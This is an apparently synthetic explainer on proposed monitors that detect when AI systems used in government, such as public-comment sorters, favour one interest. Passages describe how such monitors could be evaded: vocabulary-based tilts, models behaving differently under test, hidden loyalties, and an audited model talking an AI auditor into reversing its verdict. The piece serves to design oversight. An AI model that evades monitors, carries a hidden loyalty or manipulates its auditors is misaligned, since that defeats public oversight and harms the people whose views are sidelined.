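# Monitors that detect capture in AI-mediated governance

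## What is a capture-detection monitor?

A capture-detection monitor is software that examines the outputs of an AI system used in government for statistical signs that the system favours a particular firm, party, official or group. If it finds them, it raises an alarm that triggers an audit. If the audit confirms the alarm, the system is suspended and restored to an earlier version, and a public report is issued. Such monitors are still a proposal, and no public body appears to run one. The design borrows from the economics of regulation and from statistical methods for testing whether automated decisions are fair.

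In a hypothetical case, an environmental agency proposes a tighter limit on soot from oil refineries and receives 60,000 public comments. (The US Environmental Protection Agency had to process 700,000 when it last revised its standard for fine particles, according to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*.) The agency's staff cannot read all 60,000, so an AI system sorts them by theme, marks the objections that need a reply and writes the summary that officials rely on. In March, the company that maintains the system installs an update. From then on, the system marks the refiners' objections as needing a reply more often and files much the same objections from people who live near the refineries under "general sentiment", though no single summary looks wrong.

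The monitor logs every output and compares the log with a baseline, a standard of unbiased behaviour. In this case, the baseline combines the system's record before March with a sample of comments sorted by human readers. The log shows a shift, but that proves little, since the refiners may simply have written better comments in the spring. The monitor therefore runs a matched-pair test. It gives the system pairs of comments with identical text, one on the letterhead of a refiners' association and the other on the letterhead of a residents' association. The system favours the refiners' version more often than chance would explain, so the monitor alerts an audit office outside the agency.

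The auditors can read the system's instructions and maintenance history, which the monitor cannot. They find a line from March that gives extra weight to commenters with "operating experience", and an email in which a consultant on the refiners' payroll asked for it. The agency suspends the system and returns the sorting to staff. It then carries out two kinds of rollback. It restores the February version, which is easy, and takes on the harder task of withdrawing the summary and reopening the choices that officials based on it. Finally, it publishes what happened so that the residents can contest anything the biased summary has already influenced.

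### Capture and AI-mediated governance

Capture here means the steady steering of a public decision process towards the interest of a particular group and away from the public it should serve. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) traces the theory to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work. In his model, established firms support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep newcomers out of their market. Later scholars widened the theory to include firms that get rules weakened or left unenforced.

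Wei and colleagues call something capture only if industry influence, acting through a particular mechanism, produced an outcome that goes against the public interest. This excludes bad policies that no firm pushed for and successful lobbying for good ones. Some contact with industry is desirable, because regulators need people who know how, for example, a refinery works. For AI systems, the definition has to cover more than industry influence, since a political party, a minister or a foreign state could gain from a slanted summary as easily as a firm could.

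AI-mediated governance is public decision-making in which AI systems summarise, rank, draft, advise or decide. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, by Caputo's count. These totals probably overstate actual use. The Environmental Protection Agency's list has 82 entries, but these include pilots and retired systems, and only one deployed use is labelled high-impact. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) describes the agency's practical adoption as more aspirational than real.

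The closest real counterpart to the refinery case is Consult, a tool built by a UK government team to sort the free-text answers that people send to public consultations. Horton (2025) reported in *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that officials used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and that the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the sector's regulator. By July 2026 demand exceeded capacity, and the government was offering departments a waiting list and planning a rollout across government for 2027, according to its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026).

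On the water review, Consult reached F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers, according to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. (An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool assigns wrong labels or misses right ones.) These scores are decent evidence of accuracy but not evidence for or against capture, because an F1 score doesn't depend on whom the mistakes help. A tool could score 0.8 whether its mistakes were scattered at random or nearly all favoured the water companies.

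The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model, according to Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which carries an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and a staffer said the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) points out that US law requires agencies to publish a proposal, take comments and justify the final rule in detail, and that courts can strike down a poorly reasoned rule. By the summer, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

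Capture-detection monitors watch the software rather than the officials partly because the software has wider reach. Caputo observes that correcting one biased adjudicator among thousands barely changes an agency's overall record, whereas correcting a shared algorithm affects every case it handles. A bias in the algorithm spreads in the same way. Software is also easier to test, because an AI system will process the same letter two hundred times under different letterheads, which no official could do without noticing.

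### How an interest could get in

Capture can begin before the agency buys a model. A model that learns from an agency's past decisions may pick up whatever slant those decisions had. If the agency gave refiners' letters most of its attention for twenty years, the model learns to do the same. UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports that Consult's makers trained its algorithms partly on past government consultations, which is a sensible way to build such a tool but can also pass on old biases. Someone at the developer could also give the model a hidden loyalty, which is a preference trained in on purpose while the model's behaviour otherwise stays normal.

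The developer's open instructions matter too. Developers write rules, published or internal, that govern what a model treats as acceptable and how it handles sensitive subjects. These rules are often called a constitution or model specification. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft, that a government that buys a model also takes on these commitments, though no democratic body chose them. They grant that buyers can adjust a model, so the defaults matter most where an agency lacks the skill or mandate to change them. Under the definition above, these imported values would count as capture only if they served a particular person or group, for example if a developer's model summarised comments on AI regulation in a way that suited the developer.

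Vendors that build and control the systems through which the public takes part in rulemaking could gain leverage over the agencies that depend on them, a risk Caputo calls infrastructural capture. A vendor can make it expensive to switch to a competitor, refuse an audit by claiming trade secrets, or prioritize profitable features over those that serve the public. Building the tool in-house doesn't fully remove this risk. Consult was built in-house, but when first used it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud.

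Caputo proposes procurement remedies: contracts with audit rights, systems an agency can move to another supplier, staff who can evaluate what they buy and, for core functions, AI that the state develops itself. A monitor would be a poor substitute for these because it checks only outputs. It could catch an update that tilts summaries towards refiners, but not a vendor that uses its position to raise prices or write its own contract terms. Without audit rights, it might not even get the access it needs to run.

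Officials who configure the system can capture it most directly. As an example of propaganda risk, Caputo describes an agency that sets up its public-facing AI to stress the benefits of its own proposal, play down the costs and describe the alternatives uncharitably, none of which requires lying. Agencies already write their fact sheets this way, but a chatbot seems more neutral. The slant benefits the agency's leadership or the party behind it, which is a problem if the same leadership also runs the monitor.

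Outsiders can manipulate a system's inputs without altering the system itself. One actor can now produce thousands of distinct, plausible comments at almost no cost, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them. Flooding agencies with submissions predates this technology. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that after the 2020 election, activists sent US election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff off election work. Agencies can use AI to triage submissions, but the triage then determines who gets heard, and a biased filter creates another route to capture.

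Flooding is also the route to capture that the matched-pair test misses. The system may treat every comment alike, regardless of letterhead, and still give officials a summary that makes a manufactured opinion look like the public's. To detect this, a monitor has to examine where the comments come from as well as how the system handles them.

### What is not capture

Over many cases, ordinary errors such as misreading handwriting or inventing a citation should harm refiners and residents about equally, whereas capture favors one side. But some innocent errors also favor one side. If the line about "operating experience" had come from an engineer trying to improve accuracy rather than from a consultant's request, the outputs would have been exactly the same.

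Demographic discrimination, like capture, is a form of bias, but it concerns groups that the law protects, for instance by race, sex or disability. Researchers have spent years building statistical tests for it, and those tests can be adapted to detect capture. However, a refiners' association is not a protected class, so a system could pass every discrimination test while favouring one company in every procurement decision.

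A lawful change of policy is harder to distinguish from capture. A new government is entitled to give compliance costs more weight, and refiners may then gain and the outputs shift, just as in the refinery case. One workable test is whether anyone openly decided on the change. Caputo proposes that an agency should have to give notice and explain when a model update materially changes outcomes, the factors that drive them or the people they affect, and that an update that alters the operative standard should count as amending the rule. A shift that arrives with a software update, and that no official admits to making, would then be suspect on its face.

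A monitor that uses declared policy as its baseline can only detect capture that happens between the policy and the system's output. It will pass a system that faithfully carries out a captured policy. Policies can be captured through entirely regular procedures, which is how the established firms Stigler described got their licensing laws.

Most published research on AI and capture concerns a different problem, the capture of AI regulation, in which AI companies influence the people who write the rules for AI. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, 15 of whom described companies setting the agenda. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the methods into 27 mechanisms and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, but cautioned that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. This kind of capture can happen even if the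 government uses no AI system. The two problems are still connected, because a legislature under the industry's influence is unlikely to demand the audit rights that a monitor depends on.

### Null hypothesis, false alarms, power and base rate

The alarm in the refinery case rested on a claim about luck, which a statistical test can make exact. Suppose the monitor submits 200 matched pairs. The system treats both versions alike in 160 of them, which leaves 40 split pairs in which one version did better. The test tries to rule out the null hypothesis, which here is that the system has no lean, its answers merely vary a little from run to run, and each split pair was equally likely to go either way. If that is true, about 20 of the 40 should favour the refiners. If 30 do, the null hypothesis is doubtful, because a fair coin gives 30 or more heads in 40 throws only about once in 900 tries.

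The agency has to decide in advance how lopsided a result must be to trigger the alarm. If the threshold is 28 out of 40, a system with no lean would reach it in about 0.8 per cent of tests, which is the false alarm rate. A monitor that repeats the test every week needs a correction, since each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. The test's power is its chance of catching a lean that exists. That chance is about 82 per cent if the system favours the refiners in three out of four split pairs, but 13 per cent if it favours them in three out of five.

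Lowering the threshold catches more biased systems but also wrongly flags more honest ones. Using more pairs would ease this problem but require more computing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for agencies that filter out machine-written comments, where a stricter filter blocks more of those comments but also rejects more from real citizens.

The base rate is the share of systems that are captured. Nobody knows what it is, and it strongly affects how often the monitor's alarms are wrong. Suppose ten systems in a thousand have the strong lean, the rest have none, and the monitor tests each system once. It flags about eight of the ten. It also flags about eight of the other 990, so half of all its alarms are wrong, even though it wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred of the systems with no lean. If only one system in a thousand is captured, about nine alarms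 in ten are wrong.

These figures cover only false alarms that arise by chance. A system may favour refiners because its training data held more well-argued letters from companies than from residents. The test would then correctly reject the null hypothesis, but the alarm would still be false because nobody had captured the system. Collecting more pairs does not prevent such alarms, so they have to go to the auditors.

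## Who has proposed such monitors, and how would they be built?

No published proposal seems to describe the whole refinery monitor, though several describe parts of it. The main thing missing from them is a worked-out test of whether a system favours one interest over another.

### The closest proposals

*Open Watchbot Transparency*, a working draft by Trestman, proposes that companies running high-risk AI let outside AI agents, which he calls watchbots, inspect their systems and publish what they find. Independent developers would write the watchbots as open-source software, so that anyone could check how they work and no company could supply its own auditor. The scheme is voluntary. Trestman thinks governments would be too slow to build it, and hopes companies will join to earn the public's trust.

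A watchbot would read what goes into a model, what comes out, and the ordinary code around it. Trestman regards that code as a gap in the EU's AI Act. In one of his examples, a health company asks a fair model for a hundred treatment plans per patient, then has a second model pick one that is cheap enough. Each plan may be sound, but the choice among them favours saving money. The refinery agency could have the same problem if its model wrote ten balanced summaries and a few lines of code always forwarded the one most favourable to refiners.

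Trestman wants watchbots to flag outcomes that a system keeps choosing more often than a fair system would, which comes close to a test for capture. But the draft doesn't explain how to work out how often a fair system would choose an outcome, or how large a departure matters. It also gives the detailed report to the system's operator and only a redacted summary to the public. That makes sense if the operator wants to fix an honest mistake, but an operator who installed the bias would know to hide it. Trestman leaves other questions open, including whether a service must stop when no watchbot is available and whether an attacker could shut a service down by overwhelming its watchbot.

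The essay *Rapid fire governance* predicts that automation will strengthen the US executive far more than Congress unless Congress gets AI of its own. Since the Inspector General Act of 1978, Congress has relied on inspectors who sit inside executive agencies, partly because it has no system for hiring and managing them itself. The essay proposes AI inspectors, vetted by both branches, that would read every input and output of the executive's AI agents, along with their chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). If the inspectors found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly suspend payment for the computing that the executive's AI runs on.

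Stopping payment could shut down the comment sorter along with everything else, and the essay describes no audit before that step to catch a false alarm. The inspectors would also be looking for breaches of the Constitution, and a summary that favours refiners probably isn't one. The essay calls its ideas a mix of good and bad, and it reports no test of this proposal.

In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) report tests of a framework, also called MI9, that they developed at the bank Barclays to control AI agents while they run. It records an agent's work as a stream of events, such as setting a goal, calling a tool or passing a task to another agent. For each of the agent's goals, it builds a baseline from how often each kind of event normally occurs and in what order, then compares recent behaviour with that baseline. If a trading agent's goal is still to balance a portfolio but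 the size of its trades has changed, MI9 raises an alert, watches the agent more closely and limits its trades until a person has reviewed it. Keeping a separate baseline for each goal helps to avoid alarms when an agent has only moved to a different job.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios that a language model wrote, and a language model also did the grading. MI9 detected 99.81 per cent of the violations, compared with 93.98 and 68.52 per cent for two combinations of existing tools. The reported false positive rate of 0.0121 per cent is the share of detections that were wrong in scenarios written to contain violations, so it doesn't measure how often MI9 would flag a system that had done nothing wrong. The researchers say the framework still needs validation in live use.

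MI9 would probably miss the refinery case. Its drift detector tracks how an agent works, and after the March update the sorter still opens each comment, assigns a theme and writes a line of summary, in the same order and at the same speed. The update changed whose comments benefit, which MI9 doesn't measure. MI9 also excludes harms from training data and tampering by suppliers, so a hidden loyalty is outside its scope. A system that was biased from its first day would also supply a biased baseline.

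Writers who name capture or favouritism as the danger tend to propose something other than a monitor. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use in an administrative action. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. An essay on Policy Gradients warns that the US executive could press AI companies to build in biases or secret loyalties, and that companies might do so unasked if they expected faster approval or a better chance at a contract. Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) comes closer to measuring favouritism, reporting that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than those of others.

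### Why final outputs are not enough

A system can influence a decision by choosing what the official reads, even if it writes nothing biased. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, builds a model of this from Chinese administrative history. A ruler has the formal right to decide but can't read everything, so he depends on people who sort the papers and draft the replies. Checking their work properly would mean doing it again. Niu calls this the verification gap, and argues that real power moves to whoever does the sorting and drafting.

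After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. In time these messengers decided which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, because a famine report that reached him after he had approved a campaign could no longer affect it. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed answer to each document. The emperor could write his own instead, but approving theirs took a stroke of the brush, so the draft usually became the decision. Niu also retells a story from the Qin court, where a chancellor presented a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest learned not to correct him.

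Niu finds the same three weaknesses in AI systems. Many systems use a search step that turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, then gives the model only the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, so an objection in unusual words may never reach the model. Officials who receive a fluent draft find it easier to sign than to rewrite. And models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with whoever is asking, much as the surviving Qin officials did.

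In the refinery case, an official who asks for the main health objections might get a summary of eight comments out of 60,000. The summary may be fair to those eight. A monitor that reads only the summary will pass it, regardless of how the system chose the comments.

All of this can happen without anyone wanting a particular result, so it isn't yet capture. Niu shows where an interest could gain influence over a decision. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is one of the paper's examples of how strong that influence can be. The tax authority's algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud and sent the families it flagged into a rigid debt collection process. Case officers could still review individual files in theory, but in practice they could rarely overturn the label.

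Niu also looks for statistical evidence in data from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's score for online public services rose, the AI Incident Database, a public record compiled from press reports and investigations, became less likely to list any AI failure there the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. This estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The estimate from a second version of the analysis is significant, but it uses data from only six countries. When a country had any incidents, the score did not predict how many.

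This is weak support, because the database isn't limited to failures by governments and the study doesn't observe what any official saw. Niu accepts that the data can't show whether a government hides its failures or has fewer of them. But the case for recording what a system leaves out doesn't depend on these ten countries, because a model can't summarise a comment that the search step didn't pass to it.

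Niu proposes such a record and calls it negative provenance. For each important output, the system would save a list of the documents the model read, the documents the search found but the ranking dropped, and the passages cut for length. Each dropped document would carry a standard reason code, such as redundancy or age, and a relevance score. Reviewers could then check whether the system keeps dropping certain kinds of document, without access to the model's internals.

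Niu doesn't report testing this idea. It would miss comments that the search never found, because they wouldn't be on the list of dropped documents. The monitor would also have to draw comments at random from the full 60,000 and check where the search ranked them.

### Building the refinery monitor

No agency has built such a monitor, but the pieces above are enough to sketch one. For every comment, the agency would log the text, the sender, the theme the system assigned, whether the system marked the comment for a reply and, if it left the comment out of the summary, the reason code. The log also needs the system's version, which Caputo's dossier would already cover, and the date of every change to the system. Without the version records, nobody could connect the shift in the outputs to the March update. Recording what officials did, such as which comments they opened and how they edited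 the summary, would also help, because a bias that officials correct does less harm than one they pass on. The vendor should not be able to edit any of these records.

The next choice is how much the monitor may read. A monitor with no inside access could still watch public records. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists outside signs that AI systems are slipping out of control, including shifts in which suppliers win contracts. It concedes that outsiders can find patterns worth investigating but can't see what is happening inside. The refinery monitor needs more access because it has to read the log and submit its own test comments. Georgetown Law (2024) argues that regulators need much the same access to the companies they supervise, namely the ability to send test inputs and a right to thorough disclosures.

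The monitor could also read the model's stated reasoning, as *Rapid fire governance* proposes. But a general-purpose model's explanation may not reflect the basis of its decision, and *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that it can sound authoritative even then. An innocent explanation therefore shouldn't be enough to clear the system, though an admission of favouritism would be worth following up.

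The monitor also needs data on which interest sent each comment and which interest each output helps. Letterheads and sender details identify most organised groups, but not a consultant posing as a resident. To judge the outputs, human readers might take a random sample of 500 comments a month and decide which ones need a reply, without seeing what the system decided. They should read extra comments in the weeks after an update, when a new bias is most likely to appear.

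The labels can also hide bias. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents from three US cases, including a family screening tool in Allegheny County, and argues that agencies record public participation in categories that no longer threaten their authority. Suppose the refinery agency's only labels are "supports the limit", "wants a different limit" and "general sentiment". A comment from a resident who thinks the refinery should close could only be labelled "general sentiment". The human readers and the AI system would agree perfectly because both use the same bad category. Someone outside the agency should set the labels, or at least read the comments labelled "general sentiment".

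With labels in place, the monitor can look for patterns in the real comments. Suppose the search finds 400 relevant comments from refiners and 400 from residents. The system drops 80 of the refiners' comments (20 per cent) and 140 of the residents' (35 per cent) before it writes the summary. The code "redundant" accounts for 15 of the refiners' dropped comments and 70 of the residents', so one rule explains nearly the whole gap. That rule may be fair, since residents often send in copies of the same letter, but it may also be how the bias works.

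Matched pairs help to tell these apart. The monitor can give them to a separate copy of the system, so that no invented comment reaches an official. But the copy has to run the same version with the same settings, and it must not be able to detect the test. Trestman notes that developers can train a model to behave one way in tests and another way in use. The monitor can instead put test comments in the live queue, where they are harder to spot, but then the agency has to remove them before they get into the summary or the public record. In both cases, the monitor should build its pairs from real past comments and send the two versions at different times, since a system that receives the same text twice in a row may drop the second as a duplicate.

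Summaries need a different test, because how a summary treats one comment depends on all the others. The monitor has the whole batch of comments summarized twice, with the affiliations swapped the second time. If both summaries begin with the points under the refiners' letterhead, even though the text under it has changed, the letterhead is probably the reason.

The monitor computes several scores from all this: the number of split pairs that favoured each interest, the gap between interests in how often the system drops their comments, and how often the system departs from the human readers in one interest's favour. Each score needs its own baseline and alarm threshold. Reporting the scores separately is better than adding them up, because an auditor who sees equal treatment of matched pairs but a large gap in dropped comments knows to check the search step first.

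The alarm then has to reach someone who can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists unclear escalation among the risks of oversight itself. Under the framework, designers should set out the reporting path and say whether one organisation or several will do the overseeing. The refinery monitor should send the audit office its alarm, the split pairs, the list of dropped comments and the version history before the team running the sorter hears anything.

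Many governments would have to create such an office or give an existing one a new job. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed civil servants in AI-related roles for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, although AI agents need continuous supervision. A compliance unit that approved the sorter in January may have no procedure for handling an alarm in July. The US Government Accountability Office published a framework for AI accountability in 2021, but according to the Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society, it too depended on people to plan and carry out the oversight.

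### Fixed programs, AI judges and several monitors

The simplest monitor is a fixed program that counts labels, compares rates and raises an alarm at a set threshold. It costs little to run, and an auditor or a court can rerun it on the same log and get the same result. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* links this rigidity to what the programmer Vitalik Buterin calls credible neutrality. People can expect a rigid system to follow its rules whatever interested parties want, even though no system is really neutral.

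Schneider also points out that when rules are clear, someone will find a way to follow them while defeating their purpose. A vendor who knew that the monitor only varied letterheads could tilt the sorter towards comments containing words like "throughput" and "turnaround schedule", which refiners use and residents mostly don't. Both halves of every matched pair would contain the same words, so the program would detect no bias. A fixed program also can't judge wording. If a summary states that refiners "show" the limit is unworkable while residents "feel" it is needed, a program that counts sentences would find one for each side.

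A language model acting as judge could distinguish "show" from "feel" and label all 60,000 comments, where human readers would manage a few thousand at best. But its answers vary from run to run, it may have its own biases, and another model can persuade it to change its answer. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which one AI audited another's work. The auditor correctly found that the evidence didn't fully support the claim. The audited model admitted this but argued that follow-up testing could address the gap, and in one in eight cases the auditor changed its final verdict to "compliant".

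That is one blogger's experiment, so the exact rate means little, but the weakness is plausible. Even if an agency stopped the watched system from replying to the judge, the judge would still have to read the system's summaries, which can also be persuasive, as can public comments written with the judge in mind. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that AI monitors run the same risks as the agents they watch, and that if a monitor leads people to rely on AI more, its failures could do broad and lasting damage.

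A reasonable compromise is to have a language model label the comments and a fixed program count the labels. People can check a sample of the labels, and the model never gives a verdict that the watched system could dispute. The model's own bias is still a problem. If the same developer made the watched system and the labelling model, both may have the same hidden loyalty, in which case the labels would confirm the biased outputs.

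Using monitors from different makers reduces that risk. *Rapid fire governance* proposes something similar, with independent AI systems auditing one another. The refinery test has a 0.8 per cent false alarm rate and an 82 per cent chance of catching the strong lean. If three monitors each run it with their own pairs and any one of them can raise the alarm, the chance of catching the lean rises to about 99 per cent, but the false alarm rate triples to 2.4 per cent. If two have to agree, they catch the lean about 91 per cent of the time, and chance alone sets off a false alarm in only about one in 5,000 tests.

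Those figures hold only if the monitors make mistakes independently, and they may not do so. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so all three monitors could make the same mistake, such as rating polished corporate letters too highly. Using three monitors also requires three contracts and a rule for settling disagreements, and three organisations could leak the records.

In practice, confidentiality may determine whether an agency uses a fixed program or a language-model judge. Comments on a soot limit are mostly public, but a monitor for a benefits system would handle medical histories, and one for government contracts would handle trade secrets. A fixed program can run inside the agency using only labels and release only totals, though even a total can identify a company if the county has only one refinery. A language-model judge has to read the full text, so confidential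 records leave the agency if the company that made the model also hosts it.

*Rapid fire governance* proposes memoryless auditors, which retain nothing from an audit unless they find wrongdoing. The proposal concerns audits that involve AI companies' trade secrets, and it might work for a breach that is visible in a single record. But capture is visible only across many cases, so a monitor that discarded every case that looked clean would never detect it. The monitor would need to keep at least running totals, and the auditors would need the original records to check an alarm.

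*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* suggests that people could evaluate AI watchers without seeing the private information the watchers handle. That would be difficult here, because nobody can check how a model labelled a letter without reading the letter. Statistical agencies take a more practical approach and let approved researchers work with sensitive data in a secure environment. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recommends that public bodies consider giving researchers and civil society groups the same kind of access to AI systems when full publication would expose personal data or help people game them.

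An agency with confidential records would probably do best to start with a fixed program, run the labelling model on its own computers, and have a model from another developer relabel a sample. This costs more than using the program alone, but it keeps the records inside the agency, and auditors could review the labels on which the two models differ widely.

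## What would count as a sign of capture?

Suppose the refinery agency later proposes a rule on gas flares and receives 10,000 comments. Refiners, their suppliers and their employees send 2,000, and residents send the other 8,000. Readers find 40 distinct arguments in the comments, 20 that only industry makes and 20 that only residents make. The AI system writes a 1,000-word summary and devotes 500 of those words to industry.

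The summary is badly biased if space should be proportional to the number of commenters. Industry sent 20 per cent of the comments and got 50 per cent of the space, so each industry commenter got four times as many words as each resident. But the summary is balanced if every argument should get equal space, because each got 25 words. Cutting industry to 200 words would make the space proportional to commenters, but then each industry argument would get 10 words and each resident argument 40. No summary can meet both standards, and the figures don't show which one to use.

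A monitor needs a baseline to identify bias. At least five are possible: equal treatment in matched-pair tests, representation in proportion to the inputs, agreement with an independent panel, the system's own past behaviour, and agreement among different models. Each misses some kinds of bias, and a captured system could meet several of these baselines.

### Representation in proportion to the inputs

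Headcount makes sense if the summary is meant to tell officials how many people hold a view. But rulemaking isn't a vote, and an agency may have to answer a sound objection that only one engineer raised. Headcount also favours whoever sends the most letters. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that comment periods bring agencies massive volumes of input, often duplicative. If 6,000 of the residents' 8,000 comments were copies of one form letter and the agency counted them as a single comment, industry's share would rise from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, so whether the summary was biased would depend on how duplicates were counted.

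Counting arguments removes the reward for sending copies, but a consultant can split one complaint about cost into five arguments. The count also depends on which model does the counting. Najera, Moon and colleagues gave four language models the same 1,260 public comments and asked for the main argument of each (*When Models Disagree*, 2026). Mistral's model produced 137 different labels on average, and GPT-5.4 produced 237. Some of those labels must be different words for the same argument, but monitors that relied on different models' counts could still calculate different fair shares for industry.

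*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) adapts a more exact rule from voting theory, called justified representation, to ranking online comments. Suppose n people take part and there is room for k comments. In any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same comment, at least one person must approve of a comment that made the list. With 10,000 people and a summary of ten points, the threshold is 1,000 people. Nobody has to label anyone as industry or resident, because the groups are based on what people approve of. When the researchers applied the rule to comments about campus protests, more people approved of at least one selected comment, and other measures of quality did not get worse.

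The rule sets a minimum for how much a group is represented, but no maximum. Suppose all 8,000 residents approve of a single point about asthma. A summary with that point and nine industry points would pass, as long as most industry commenters approved of at least one of the nine. The rule would catch a system that shut residents out but not one that let industry dominate. It also doesn't protect a toxicologist whose objection nobody else thought of. And agencies don't ask people which other comments they approve of, so a monitor would have to estimate this from the text.

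Even a system nobody has tampered with is unlikely to give every view its proportionate space. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 3,000 people in the US to write an opinion on one of ten questions and had language models summarise the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated how well a summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether it was suitable for making policy. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries from 18 language models.

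To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans held a different view. Every model represented these self-described minority opinions less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was about 0.02 for a question about how AI changes people's lives and reached 0.08 for tariffs, slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. When the researchers picked the comparison group at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

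They also tried defining minorities by what people wrote rather than how they saw themselves, using software to pick out unusual opinions. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. But the two groups overlapped by less than 10 per cent. One person gave a common answer, that judging the tariffs would take more data, but felt alone in thinking so. Another gave a rare one, that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but didn't think of it as a minority view. A finding that a system neglects minorities therefore depends on how the researchers define a minority.

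The gaps come from the trained model's scores, which correlate with human ratings at only about 0.48. The model may be worse at recognising an unusual opinion even when the summary includes it, which would exaggerate the gaps. The comparison with random groups doesn't rule that out.

If an honest system does give minority views less than their proportional share, that gap can hide capture. Suppose industry sends 20 per cent of the comments on flares, and an honest system would give it 15 per cent of the summary because its view is in the minority. A refiners' consultant then gets someone to tilt the system, and industry's share of the summary rises to 20 per cent. By headcount, the captured summary looks fairer than the honest one. A monitor therefore has to compare the system with what an uncaptured system would do with the same comments, which may be some way from exact proportion.

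### Equal treatment in matched-pair tests

A matched-pair test checks whether the same text does better under a refiner's letterhead than under a resident's. People who disagree about how much space industry's views deserve could still accept the result. The test would miss floods of manufactured comments and a preference for refiners' vocabulary.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) comes close to such a test, but it examines language instead of interest. The study used 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches in total. Five language models summarised each debate from the speeches in their original languages, and again from the official English translations. Each model used four summarising methods, producing 2,000 summaries in all.

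To score a summary, another model tried to infer from it what each speaker had said, and software compared the result with the original speech. If the summary left a speaker out or credited her with an opponent's view, the result wouldn't match her speech. Three experts checked the model's work for 30 speakers and found it accurate 96 per cent of the time.

Speakers of less common languages fared worse, as the researchers had expected. This happened even when the models read everything in English, so a model's weak grasp of a language can't be the whole explanation. The official translations may have lost something, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. The scoring software may also handle those languages poorly. The paired transcripts didn't show which of these other explanations was right. A matched-pair test on letterheads could likewise show an agency that the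 letterhead matters but not why.

Speaking order mattered more than language. Most models neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and two small models ignored many of them completely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference, but summarising in stages helped. In this method, the model reduced each speech to its issues, positions, arguments and proposals before combining them.

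Once the stages had evened out the effect of speaking order, Phi-4, one of the small models, represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties. The Claude models had a similar tilt. They mostly left out more of what the other parties had said rather than misreporting it, so checking each sentence of a summary for accuracy would not have revealed the tilt.

The flares summary could have the same faults. If refiners file on the last day and the system gives most weight to what it reads last, refiners would gain without anyone having planned it. A matched-pair test that always placed their version last would make this look like favouritism. The monitor should put both versions at random points in the pile. It should also fix or adjust for any strong order effect before reporting a system as clean, because in Phi-4 that effect had hidden the party tilt.

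### Agreement with an independent panel

A panel of human readers can catch some of what matched pairs miss. If the system prefers comments that mention "throughput", readers who see the comments without letterheads will mark many residents' objections as needing a reply even though the system did not. But the panel's judgement then becomes the standard, and people read comments differently. Retired refinery engineers and asthma patients might each be consistent and still disagree about which objections deserve an answer. The agency could include both groups and report where they disagree.

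The panel also has to stay independent of the system it is checking. Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 comments, then showed that person the four models' labels. The annotator changed 21 labels, 12 of them to a label that a model had proposed. This is slight evidence because there was only one annotator, and some of the changes may have been improvements. But a panel that has seen the system's answers can no longer check them independently, so its members should finish labeling before they see those answers.

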